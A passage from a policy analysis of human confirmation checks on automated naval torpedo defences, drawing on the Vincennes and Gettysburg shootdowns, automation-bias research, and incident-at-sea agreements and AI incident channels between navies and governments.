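The person making the check has to be able to refuse. They need a control that works in time and superiors who will accept a reasonable refusal even if it turns out to be wrong. Without that protection, a junior officer has a strong incentive to approve.

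The navy must also decide beforehand what the system does if the officer doesn't respond. It can launch decoys by default against a torpedo 2 km away, but it must hold counterfire unless the officer approves it. Otherwise it will fire whenever the officer is busy with something else.

### What a check does to the false alarms

On average, the 20 ships will have 14.4 false alarms during their month on alert. An independent check that catches 90% of them leaves 1.4. An officer who relies on the same display as the software and catches only 30% leaves 10.1. Under the table's assumptions, either check also rejects 5% of real alarms.

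| Check | False alarms that pass | Chance a passed alarm is real, crisis | Chance a passed alarm is real, war |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 0.6% | 38% |
| Same display, catches 30% | 10.1 | 0.8% | 46% |
| Independent evidence, catches 90% | 1.4 | 5.6% | 86% |

In the crisis, even an alarm confirmed by the better check is about 94% likely to be false. A captain who hears "confirmed" may easily forget this. With the invented costs used earlier, the 5.6% chance that the alarm is real is just below the 5.9% needed to justify an interceptor and far below the 80% needed for counterfire.

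Because the check has a 5% error rate, an officer in the war wrongly rejects a real alarm about once every two months.

A second officer, like a second sensor, helps only if that officer has different evidence from the first. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of false alarms would leave 0.14 a month, or about one every seven months.

### USS Vincennes, July 1988

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had correct data on Iran Air 655 in front of them when they shot it down. The official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), used the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony to reconstruct the seven minutes between take-off and the missiles' impact.

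The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack around 4 July. The airliner took off 27 minutes late from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. It flew towards the ship inside a civilian air corridor, climbing throughout. The table gives times in UTC and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What the ship's system recorded | What people reported or did |
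|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 miles away, with a civilian identification code | An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, still only the civilian code | The identification supervisor reported a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | An officer told the captain it might be an airliner |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain, who had planned to fire at this distance, waited |
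| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles | Soon afterwards, an operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles | The ship launched two missiles |

Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of the aircraft as a possible threat. A stationary ship with a torpedo 5 km away would have slightly less time.

The mistaken F-14 report probably began with an electronic identification signal sent to the wrong place. Aircraft answer these signals with a code, and some codes are for military aircraft only. The supervisor selected the airliner on his screen but left the signal aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground could have answered, and its code would then have appeared to belong to the airliner. The ship's main system never linked a military code to the airliner.

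The altitude error is harder to explain. Three other people supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but they may not have reached that conclusion independently. Navy medical specialists suggested as an explanation "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously fit data to what they expect.

The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the operators' report without looking at the altitude on his own console. He later said, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers had moved the adviser, his best air-defence officer, to a seat beside him and put a less experienced officer in his usual post. General George Crist, who headed the American command for the region, concluded in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that the change had removed a double check. The adviser was also relaying radio reports on the gunboats and the aircraft. The large screens in front of the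 captain could not show altitude.

An officer called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members identified it as a civilian flight. They said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, but he did not remember hearing it. The frigate's captain judged that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere.

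The airliner's failure to answer warnings also counted against it, though this was weak evidence of an attack. Five of the nine warnings went out on a military frequency. Fogarty thought that the pilot, busy after take-off, was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

Past encounters could also have misled the crew. In the month before, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft, including 125 Iranian military aircraft and only two airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in a single week that July. Although airliners were common in the sky, they made up few of the aircraft that ships challenged, probably because crews recognised most of them.

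The senior officers who endorsed the report disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any one correction would have changed the outcome, since without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". If Crowe was right, treating unidentified aircraft as hostile by default did more harm than misreading the altitude.

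The false altitude also persisted after the shooting. In his first public account, Crowe said the aircraft had been diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The cruiser's report to its superiors put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. The airliner had climbed through 7,800 feet earlier, but descended through it only as it fell, about half a minute after the first missile hit.

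### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Shortly before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The first hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed "one to two plane lengths" behind another jet, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the cruiser's crew had mistaken the lost jet for an incoming missile.

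The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the system that identifies friendly aircraft had been unreliable for weeks, and that the data link that shares positions between ships and jets had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the displays marked the two jets "unknown". People assumed that the link and the identification system were working, so they gave too much weight to the missing friendly signal.

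The investigators still concluded that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting, according to Task & Purpose. They blamed a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly enough to stop a colleague's mistake. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also cited too little joint training and poor cohesion within the group.

The carrier group's staff first saw signs of trouble when their lawyer noticed friendly markings on what others had taken for an anti-ship missile. Then somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

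An earlier order would probably not have saved the first jet, because the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. But the crew had also targeted a third jet, and nobody knew the shooting was over. A 50-knot torpedo travels about 7 km in almost five minutes. A navy should therefore practise stopping a response as well as approving one.

### What carries over to sonar

Mistakes would spread in much the same way on a ship listening for torpedoes. An operator or a program attaches a label to a contact, others repeat it, and the captain hears several people agree. The operator can counter this by reporting the measurement along with the label, so that listeners can tell which part is an inference: "noise on 060 or 120, software says torpedo, radar shows a motorboat on 060".

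Sonar gives an officer weaker evidence to check than the crew of the Vincennes had. On the Vincennes, a glance at a console would have corrected the mistaken altitude. A sonar officer who looks at the console may find only a bearing and a noise, with no distance, and the correct answer may not be available anywhere on the ship. Torpedoes have no equipment that answers an identification signal, and the crew of a submerged submarine can't quickly call to say that they are being shot at.

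A crew that hears no pings cannot rule out a torpedo, because some torpedoes follow a ship's noise. Similarly, Rogers held fire at 20 miles partly because his crew had detected no fighter radar, but F-14s could fly with their radar off.

Both cruisers fired missiles at aircraft with people on board, so these cases are most relevant to counterfire. They are weak evidence that a captain should have to approve a towed decoy, because a decoy would have harmed nobody in either case.

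### Experiments on over-trust

Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its reliability justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

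Each participant had five practice rounds with feedback and then judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a "human analyst" or an "AI algorithm" then offered an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants switched their answers 23% of the time. The design suggests that the advice was wrong in half the rounds. If so, it also contradicted the participant in about half of them, and people gave way in nearly half of those disagreements.

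People with a little background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers after advice from the AI. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the chance of switching by less than two percentage points, so marking a classifier's label as provisional may do little to make a crew more careful.

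Switching can be reasonable, because participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The 23% measures how much people relied on the adviser, whether or not they should have.

The participants were also members of the public, looking at pictures with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn consider them a fair substitute for the fairly junior personnel who do such identification work. The comparison is less convincing for sonar operators, who have years of training. People with a perfect practice score switched their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong, so skill seems to give some protection against being swayed.

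Participants in the study gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A sonar operator could do the same when there is time, and the officer would know to look more closely if the operator and the software disagreed. Among participants with low self-confidence, the share of switches to the right answer after seeing the advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased, which suggests that teaching crews how the software works is worthwhile.

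Newer work on military decision support is mostly argument rather than experiment. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) advises commanders to ask what a system is meant for, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how its operator understands its output. It treats the operator and the machine as a single system. On that view, testing the software alone cannot show whether human confirmation works.

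In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that labels such as "human-in-the-loop" do not describe how a weapon behaves in practice, since some weapons can switch between human approval and automatic action. They also warn that over-trust makes failures harder to notice. These are good reasons to expect a human check to fail sometimes, but the paper does not measure how often.

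### People as the safeguard and as the source of error

Involving more people in a decision to attack helps only if one of them can stop the attack. The record gives some support to those who want a person to approve every serious response. Rogers held fire at 20 miles when he had permission to shoot, and in 1964 Captain Herrick asked for a full evaluation before any further action in the Gulf of Tonkin. But the missile launch and the air strikes still followed. On both cruisers, and in 1964, somebody had doubts or better information, and the people giving the orders did not act on it.

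The opposing argument is that people made most of the historical errors and software would make fewer. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988 that the leaked findings on Vincennes blamed the operators rather than Aegis, the ship's combat system. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data.

Counting errors can't show whether people or software have the higher error rate, because people made nearly all the decisions. For example, if people made 1,000 decisions and got 10 wrong, while software made 10 and got 1 wrong, people would account for 10 of the 11 errors even though the software's error rate would be ten times as high.

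Correct data do not guarantee a correct decision either. Aegis recorded the airliner's climb but was not designed to tell one type of aircraft from another. A system that automatically fired at any unidentified aircraft that came within ten miles and ignored warnings would have shot down the same airliner. On Gettysburg, software given the same faulty inputs would also have found two unknown aircraft approaching.

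In some accidents, the automation itself failed. In 2003, two accidents involving the American Patriot missile system killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and identification, made worse by a habit of leaving it on its automated settings. The operators were supposed to catch the system's errors but did not catch these.

The evidence gives more support to combining software and people than to choosing between them. Software is good at keeping an accurate record under stress, and people can notice when that record makes no sense. Software can also check people. A program could have warned the Vincennes crew that the aircraft they called descending was climbing, and Crowe suggested something close to this when he proposed adding "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens. On a ship listening for torpedoes, the equivalent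 would be a message that the radar shows a boat on the same bearing as the alarm.

### Signs that confirmation has become a formality

A fleet's staff can usually tell from the logs whether officers are really checking alarms:

- Officers almost never refuse. In the crisis example, a good check would refuse about 13 of the 14 or 15 alarms in a month. Even in the war, it would refuse more than half.
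- Approvals come faster than anyone could have looked at a second source.
- Officers have to justify a refusal in writing but not an approval.
- After approving a response, officers cannot name any evidence for it except the alarm.
- The person who makes the check has another urgent job at the same time, as the air-defence adviser on Vincennes did.
- A radar or data link that the check depends on has been faulty for weeks, and the approval rate has not changed.

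Certification does not rule out these problems. Vincennes had the highest readiness ratings before it deployed, and the watchkeepers in Gettysburg's carrier group had trained and certified to provide the backup they failed to give.

### Drills with planted false contacts

Drills can measure whether an officer will refuse a mistaken response, which can only be inferred from the logs. Exercise staff feed a recording of a motorboat or a whale into the sonar display without telling the crew, and see what the officer does. In 1988 Fogarty recommended a similar practice for air defence, in which some of the target drones in live missile exercises would fly like airliners, with civilian codes, close to simulated attackers.

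Ten planted contacts are enough to tell a good check from a poor one. A crew that catches 90% of false alarms will almost certainly catch at least seven of the ten, while a crew that catches 30% has about a 1% chance. A single ship in the example would need more than a year on alert to encounter ten false alarms naturally.

The drills also need exercise torpedoes, because a crew that refuses everything would score perfectly on planted contacts. Staff should add a distraction, such as a fire or a fault in another weapon, because both cruisers' crews made their mistakes while much else was going on. In some runs, the crew should learn halfway through that the contact was harmless, so staff can time how long they take to stop.

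A crew that has had many planted contacts may dismiss a real torpedo as another drill. If the crew believes a planted contact is real, its reaction may alarm a foreign submarine nearby. Planted contacts are safest before a deployment, with the launchers disconnected and no foreign vessels close enough to hear.

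## Signals, agreements and hotlines between navies

A navy cannot train a foreign submarine's crew, so it can influence how that crew reacts only by agreeing on signals and rules with the other government beforehand and explaining afterwards what its own ship did. Four main arrangements of this kind cover American, Russian and Chinese ships.

| Arrangement | Does it bind? | Submarines | Sonar | Simulated attacks | Uncrewed or automated systems |
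|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 (United States and Soviet Union, now Russia) | Yes | Only on the surface | No rule | Banned | Crewed ships and aircraft only, no rule on automatic modes |
| US-China maritime consultations, 1998 | Yes, but only to hold talks | No rules of conduct | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | No | Included, but with no rules for submerged ones | No rule | Discouraged | Includes aerial drones, does not mention uncrewed vessels |
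| US-China memorandum on encounters, 2014 | As a political commitment | Rules for the surface and the air only | No rule | Discouraged | No separate rules |

### The 1972 agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews harassed each other at sea, and some of their ships collided. The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American crews, lists what the agreement prohibits. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, launch objects towards them in a way that endangers them, light up their bridges with searchlights or interfere with their communications.

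The United States insisted that its incidents-at-sea treaty with the Soviet Union leave out rules for encounters between submarines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. This was probably because American submarines were quieter and often followed Soviet ones. Ships exercising with submarines do have to show a signal that a submarine is in the area, as Raynova notes in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016). The signal helps prevent collisions, but a foreign submarine's crew cannot see it from under water.

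A ship could break the agreement by launching a decoy dangerously close to a surfaced Russian submarine, but not a submerged one. The agreement makes no exception for automatic equipment on a crewed ship, so a captain could not excuse a dangerous launch by blaming the software.

The two navies share a code of signals, talk directly after an incident and discuss disputed cases at regular reviews. The U.S. Navy credits these procedures with greatly reducing friction, but they did not prevent deliberate confrontations. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* describes one in the Black Sea in 1988, when Soviet ships bumped American warships in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The agreement applies only outside territorial waters.

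Other NATO members, including Greece, Portugal and Turkey, signed similar agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. American and Russian delegations celebrated the 40th anniversary of the original agreement together in 2012. With Russia at war in Ukraine, the naval historian Winkler (2022) suggested in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the lack of celebrations for the 50th might not be a bad thing.

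### The 2014 Code

In April 2014 the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a forum whose members include the American and Chinese navies, approved the voluntary *Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea* (2014) at Qingdao in China. The vote passed by an overwhelming majority, according to the U.S. Pacific Fleet. The code gives crews radio channels and standard phrases. Crews can call a vessel they cannot identify "unknown station", adding its position, course and speed. Captains decide whether to exchange information, and the symposium does not settle disputes.

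The Code advises a "prudent commander" to avoid simulated attacks and discharging weapons or other objects towards vessels he encounters. A launched decoy is such an object. But a commander can apply this advice only if he knows where the other vessel is, and the frigate's commander in the invented encounter did not know about the submarine.

Governments also disagree about where such rules apply. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by Marine Link said that the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) applied regardless of territorial claims, while regional analysts thought China was ambiguous about which waters it claimed. In *CUES and Its Significance to Maritime Safety*, a presentation from China's National Defence University, Zhao (2014) described the Code as a tool for cooperation and transparency that emphasises safety.

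In November 2023, divers from the Australian frigate HMAS Toowoomba were clearing fishing nets from its propellers. Australia said a Chinese destroyer acknowledged a warning about the divers, then came closer and used its sonar, causing minor injuries. China denied this. Australia could appeal to the general duty to operate safely, but no rule specifically limited the use of sonar near people.

### China and the United States

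The 1998 consultation agreement set up regular talks on maritime safety between the American and Chinese defence ministries. It did not prevent a collision in April 2001 between an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died. Another close encounter in August 2014 caused no casualties but pushed Washington to seek firmer rules. The National Interest's *MOUs* describes the two memoranda that followed in November, one on rules of behaviour for encounters and the other on notice of major military activities.

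Dangerous encounters continued, and in September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer USS Decatur in the South China Sea. China suspended the maritime consultations in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until April 2024. If a false alarm had frightened a submarine's crew during those 20 months, the officers who knew each other from the talks would have had no scheduled meeting to discuss it.

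### Why submarines are the hard case

A surface ship's crew can radio another ship and get an answer within seconds. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so a submerged submarine usually has to come near the surface or trail an antenna to receive a message. To reply, it generally has to raise a mast, which may give away its position. If a submarine collects its messages every 12 hours, an explanation sent through the two capitals would take six hours on average to reach the captain, while the exchange of decoys in the invented example took 21 seconds.

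A hotline is therefore too slow to stop such an exchange, but it can still influence what governments do over the following hours, including whether they order a retaliatory strike.

An underwater telephone, which many warships carry, would be faster. It transmits speech as sound over a few kilometres, so the ship's crew could broadcast an agreed signal meaning "false alarm, no weapon fired" in every direction without first finding the submarine. But both navies would have to teach their crews the signal. In 1962 the United States told Moscow about its signalling charges, but the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 apparently never got the message.

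An attacker could also send the signal as a trick. Suppose the submarine's captain thinks there is a 30% chance of an attack. After a real false alarm, a ship sends the signal 90% of the time, and an attacker sends it 10% of the time. These figures are invented. If the captain hears the signal, the chance of an attack falls to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 4.5\%$$

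If attackers sent the signal half the time, hearing it would still lower the chance of an attack to 19%. With the original figures, if the captain hears nothing, the chance rises to about 79%. Once crews expect the signal, a ship with a broken transmitter looks more dangerous than it would have before. Crews would therefore need to test the equipment regularly and learn not to treat silence as proof of an attack.

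### The first hour after a false alarm

Suppose the frigate's system has launched two decoys and sent a ping, and the crew then finds the motorboat on radar. The captain should immediately stop further automatic launches and pings. The torpedo alarm and the towed decoy can stay on, because a real torpedo may still be coming and neither is likely to frighten anyone much. The captain should also warn nearby allied ships that the noise is from decoys.

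Next, the crew should copy the raw sound from the hydrophones, the software's labels and version, the alarm settings, the radar picture and the voice circuits before the equipment overwrites the evidence. If the crew keeps only the label "torpedo", nobody can later find out whether it was wrong.

U.S. Navy crews have to provide similar records after an incident with a Russian ship: a chronology, a reconstruction on a chart and an account of any discrepancy with their earlier reports. Clear video is "by far the most convincing evidence", according to the Navy's instruction, but a camera is of little use under water. The equivalent there is a sound recording, which navies are much less willing to share.

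The first report to headquarters should go out within minutes and state any doubt in the same sentence as the claim. It might read, "Torpedo alarm on 060 or 120, probably false, motorboat on 060, bearing 120 not yet checked, two decoys launched." Anyone who forwards the report should keep the word "probably" in it. In the Gulf of Tonkin, Captain Herrick passed on the warning of an attack as fact and sent his doubts about the battle hours later in a separate cable.

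After an automatic launch, headquarters can tell the other side when and roughly where it happened, what the ship launched, that the device carried no explosives and that automatic launches have stopped. The American instruction lets the head of the Navy discuss an incident with the Russian naval attaché soon after it happens, and specifies that these conversations are not diplomatic protests. That makes it easier to admit a mistake. Neither officer has to disclose whether a submarine was there.

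### Reasons to stay silent

The main objection to telling the other side about false alarms is secrecy. If a navy reported every one, its opponent could estimate how often the system fails, where the navy's ships are and perhaps which sounds trigger false alarms. The 20 ships in the example would have about 14 alarms a month to report. If the navy reported only those near a suspected submarine, each report would also reveal that it had probably detected one.

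Navies would solve that last problem by reporting every decoy they launched, whether or not anyone seemed to be listening. With the invented figures used earlier, a foreign submarine would be close enough to hear the response to fewer than one of the 14 false alarms, so a foreign navy would learn almost nothing from a notice about whether the ship had found its submarine.

If a submarine crew had already heard the decoys and knew roughly where the ship was, they would learn little from a short notice except that the launch was a mistake. Their headquarters would also learn the ship's position, but the navy sending the notice could name a wide area instead of an exact point. It would not need to explain which sound the software had misidentified.

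When a government wrongly denies involvement in an incident at sea, foreign governments have reason to doubt its later denials, even true ones. In April 2015 a submerged submarine snagged the nets of the trawler Karen in the Irish Sea and dragged the boat backwards. The British authorities at first denied that one of their submarines was involved, and suspicion fell on Russia. Britain admitted responsibility in September.

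A government that reports an incident in haste may also have to correct its account, and can then look as if it had lied. The first official account of the Iran Air shooting in 1988, for example, gave the wrong altitude for the airliner. The first notice should therefore include only what the ship did, which its crew knows, and leave the cause for later.

An opponent might also exploit the procedure by launching decoys to find out how a submarine reacts, then calling each launch a false alarm. One such notice would not prove deception, but ten in a month from the same area would be suspicious, so neither navy should agree to accept every explanation it receives.

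A prompt, limited notice is most justified when the ship has launched something or sent a ping. If the alarm only alerted the crew, nobody outside the ship heard anything, and there is little to gain from disclosing it.

### Proposed rules for autonomous vessels

Rules for uncrewed vessels have fallen behind their use. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider from the sea off the Philippines while the survey ship operating it, also American, was nearby. The survey ship's crew radioed to ask for the glider back. According to the Pentagon, the Chinese crew acknowledged the call but left with the glider. China returned it five days later. China is rapidly expanding its own fleet of gliders and large underwater drones, according to Erickson, so similar disputes could involve Chinese equipment in the future.

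The law is unsettled on when an uncrewed craft counts as a ship or vessel. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* points out that many maritime rules, including the duty to help people in danger at sea, assume a crew. The European Defence Agency's *Best Practice Guide for Unmanned Maritime Systems Handling, Operations, Design and Regulations* (2022) contains a code of conduct and a policy for avoiding collisions. Both are useful for safe operation, but neither is an agreement with an opponent about decoys or weapons.

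In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an incidents agreement for autonomous vehicles, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree in advance how their vehicles should behave when they meet. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous systems and keeping them out of certain areas. A marking might help a surface crew see that nobody is aboard a drone, but a submarine crew would need a sound signal, which would reveal a drone designed to be quiet.

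Marked operating areas have precedents. A 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union provides for "special caution areas", where neither side may dangerously hamper the other's operations. The Royal Navy's *Fishing Vessel Avoidance* (2002) is a code for keeping submerged submarines clear of fishing boats, and Britain also broadcasts warnings of submarine exercises. These measures did not protect the trawler Karen, which was fishing when a submarine's crew mistook it for a merchant ship. Announced areas are best suited to exercises and trials, because a navy on patrol in a crisis will rarely want to reveal where its submarines are.

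States could also notify each other when their ships' torpedo defences are on automatic. The United States and China could add this to their memorandum on major military activities. A submarine captain who knew a ship's defences were on automatic would have more reason to think a sudden decoy launch was a mistake. However, the notice might look like a threat, as in the RAND wargame, where players showed determination by giving their machines more freedom. The notice could also tempt an opponent to test the system.

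Nobody outside a ship can verify how its automated defence is set. An officer can change the setting with a switch, and engineers can rewrite the software in port after an inspection. Showing the other side the code would reveal how the defence works without proving that the ship was using that version.

Rules about behaviour are easier to check. The 1972 agreement prohibits aiming a gun at a ship, whatever the captain intended, and both crews can film it. Two navies could similarly agree that a ship will not ping repeatedly at a submarine that has surfaced, and crews could record violations and bring them to a review. The navies could also agree that a ship will not launch more than one set of decoys an hour without human approval. A submarine crew could count the launches but not tell whether a person had approved them, so a plain limit of one set an hour in peacetime would be easier to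 verify. Even then, the submarine's government could complain only by admitting that its submarine had been there.

### Declarations and talks on military AI

The United States launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but not China or Russia. It calls for realistic testing and for the ability to detect when a system behaves in unintended ways and switch it off. A navy that followed this advice would build a working off switch into its torpedo defence. The declaration is not legally binding and does not create a procedure for telling another navy about a false alarm.

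At the third summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them. The United States had endorsed the document from the previous summit, held in Seoul in 2024, so support among the largest naval powers was shrinking.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement and must report to the convention's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Even if the conference decided to negotiate a treaty, states would still have to draft and ratify it, so new UN rules will not govern torpedo defences soon.

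An agreement reached in the talks might cover an automatic interceptor or automatic counterfire, but it probably wouldn't cover an acoustic decoy, which the American directive on autonomous weapons also leaves out.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. China's statement the next day called it a channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither announcement mentioned military systems.

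The channel was far from ready. The summit had ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). A week later, the United States was still preparing to propose an emergency notification system (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He gave no start date for the channel and did not explain how alerts would work (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

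Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication about AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. The article does not say that the channel had opened, and neither government has publicly reported using it.

The planned US-China AI incident channel probably would not cover torpedo defences. Bessent described it as a way to report serious incidents involving each country's superintelligence models. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution gave the example closest to a military one, saying that an incident affecting nuclear command systems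 should quickly reach both leaders. A decoy launcher that follows fixed rules might not count as AI, although it could alarm a submarine's crew as much as an AI-controlled one.

The two governments would also have to agree which incidents are serious enough to report. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in a period of tension, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Protecting such information would be especially difficult in incidents involving submarines.

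The two defence ministries have a telephone link, which they agreed to set up in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. This link and the maritime consultations still suit a false torpedo alarm better than the AI channel does, because naval officers can take part in them. The two navies could practise by sending each other notices about harmless decoys in quiet periods, and measure how long a message takes to reach an officer who understands it.
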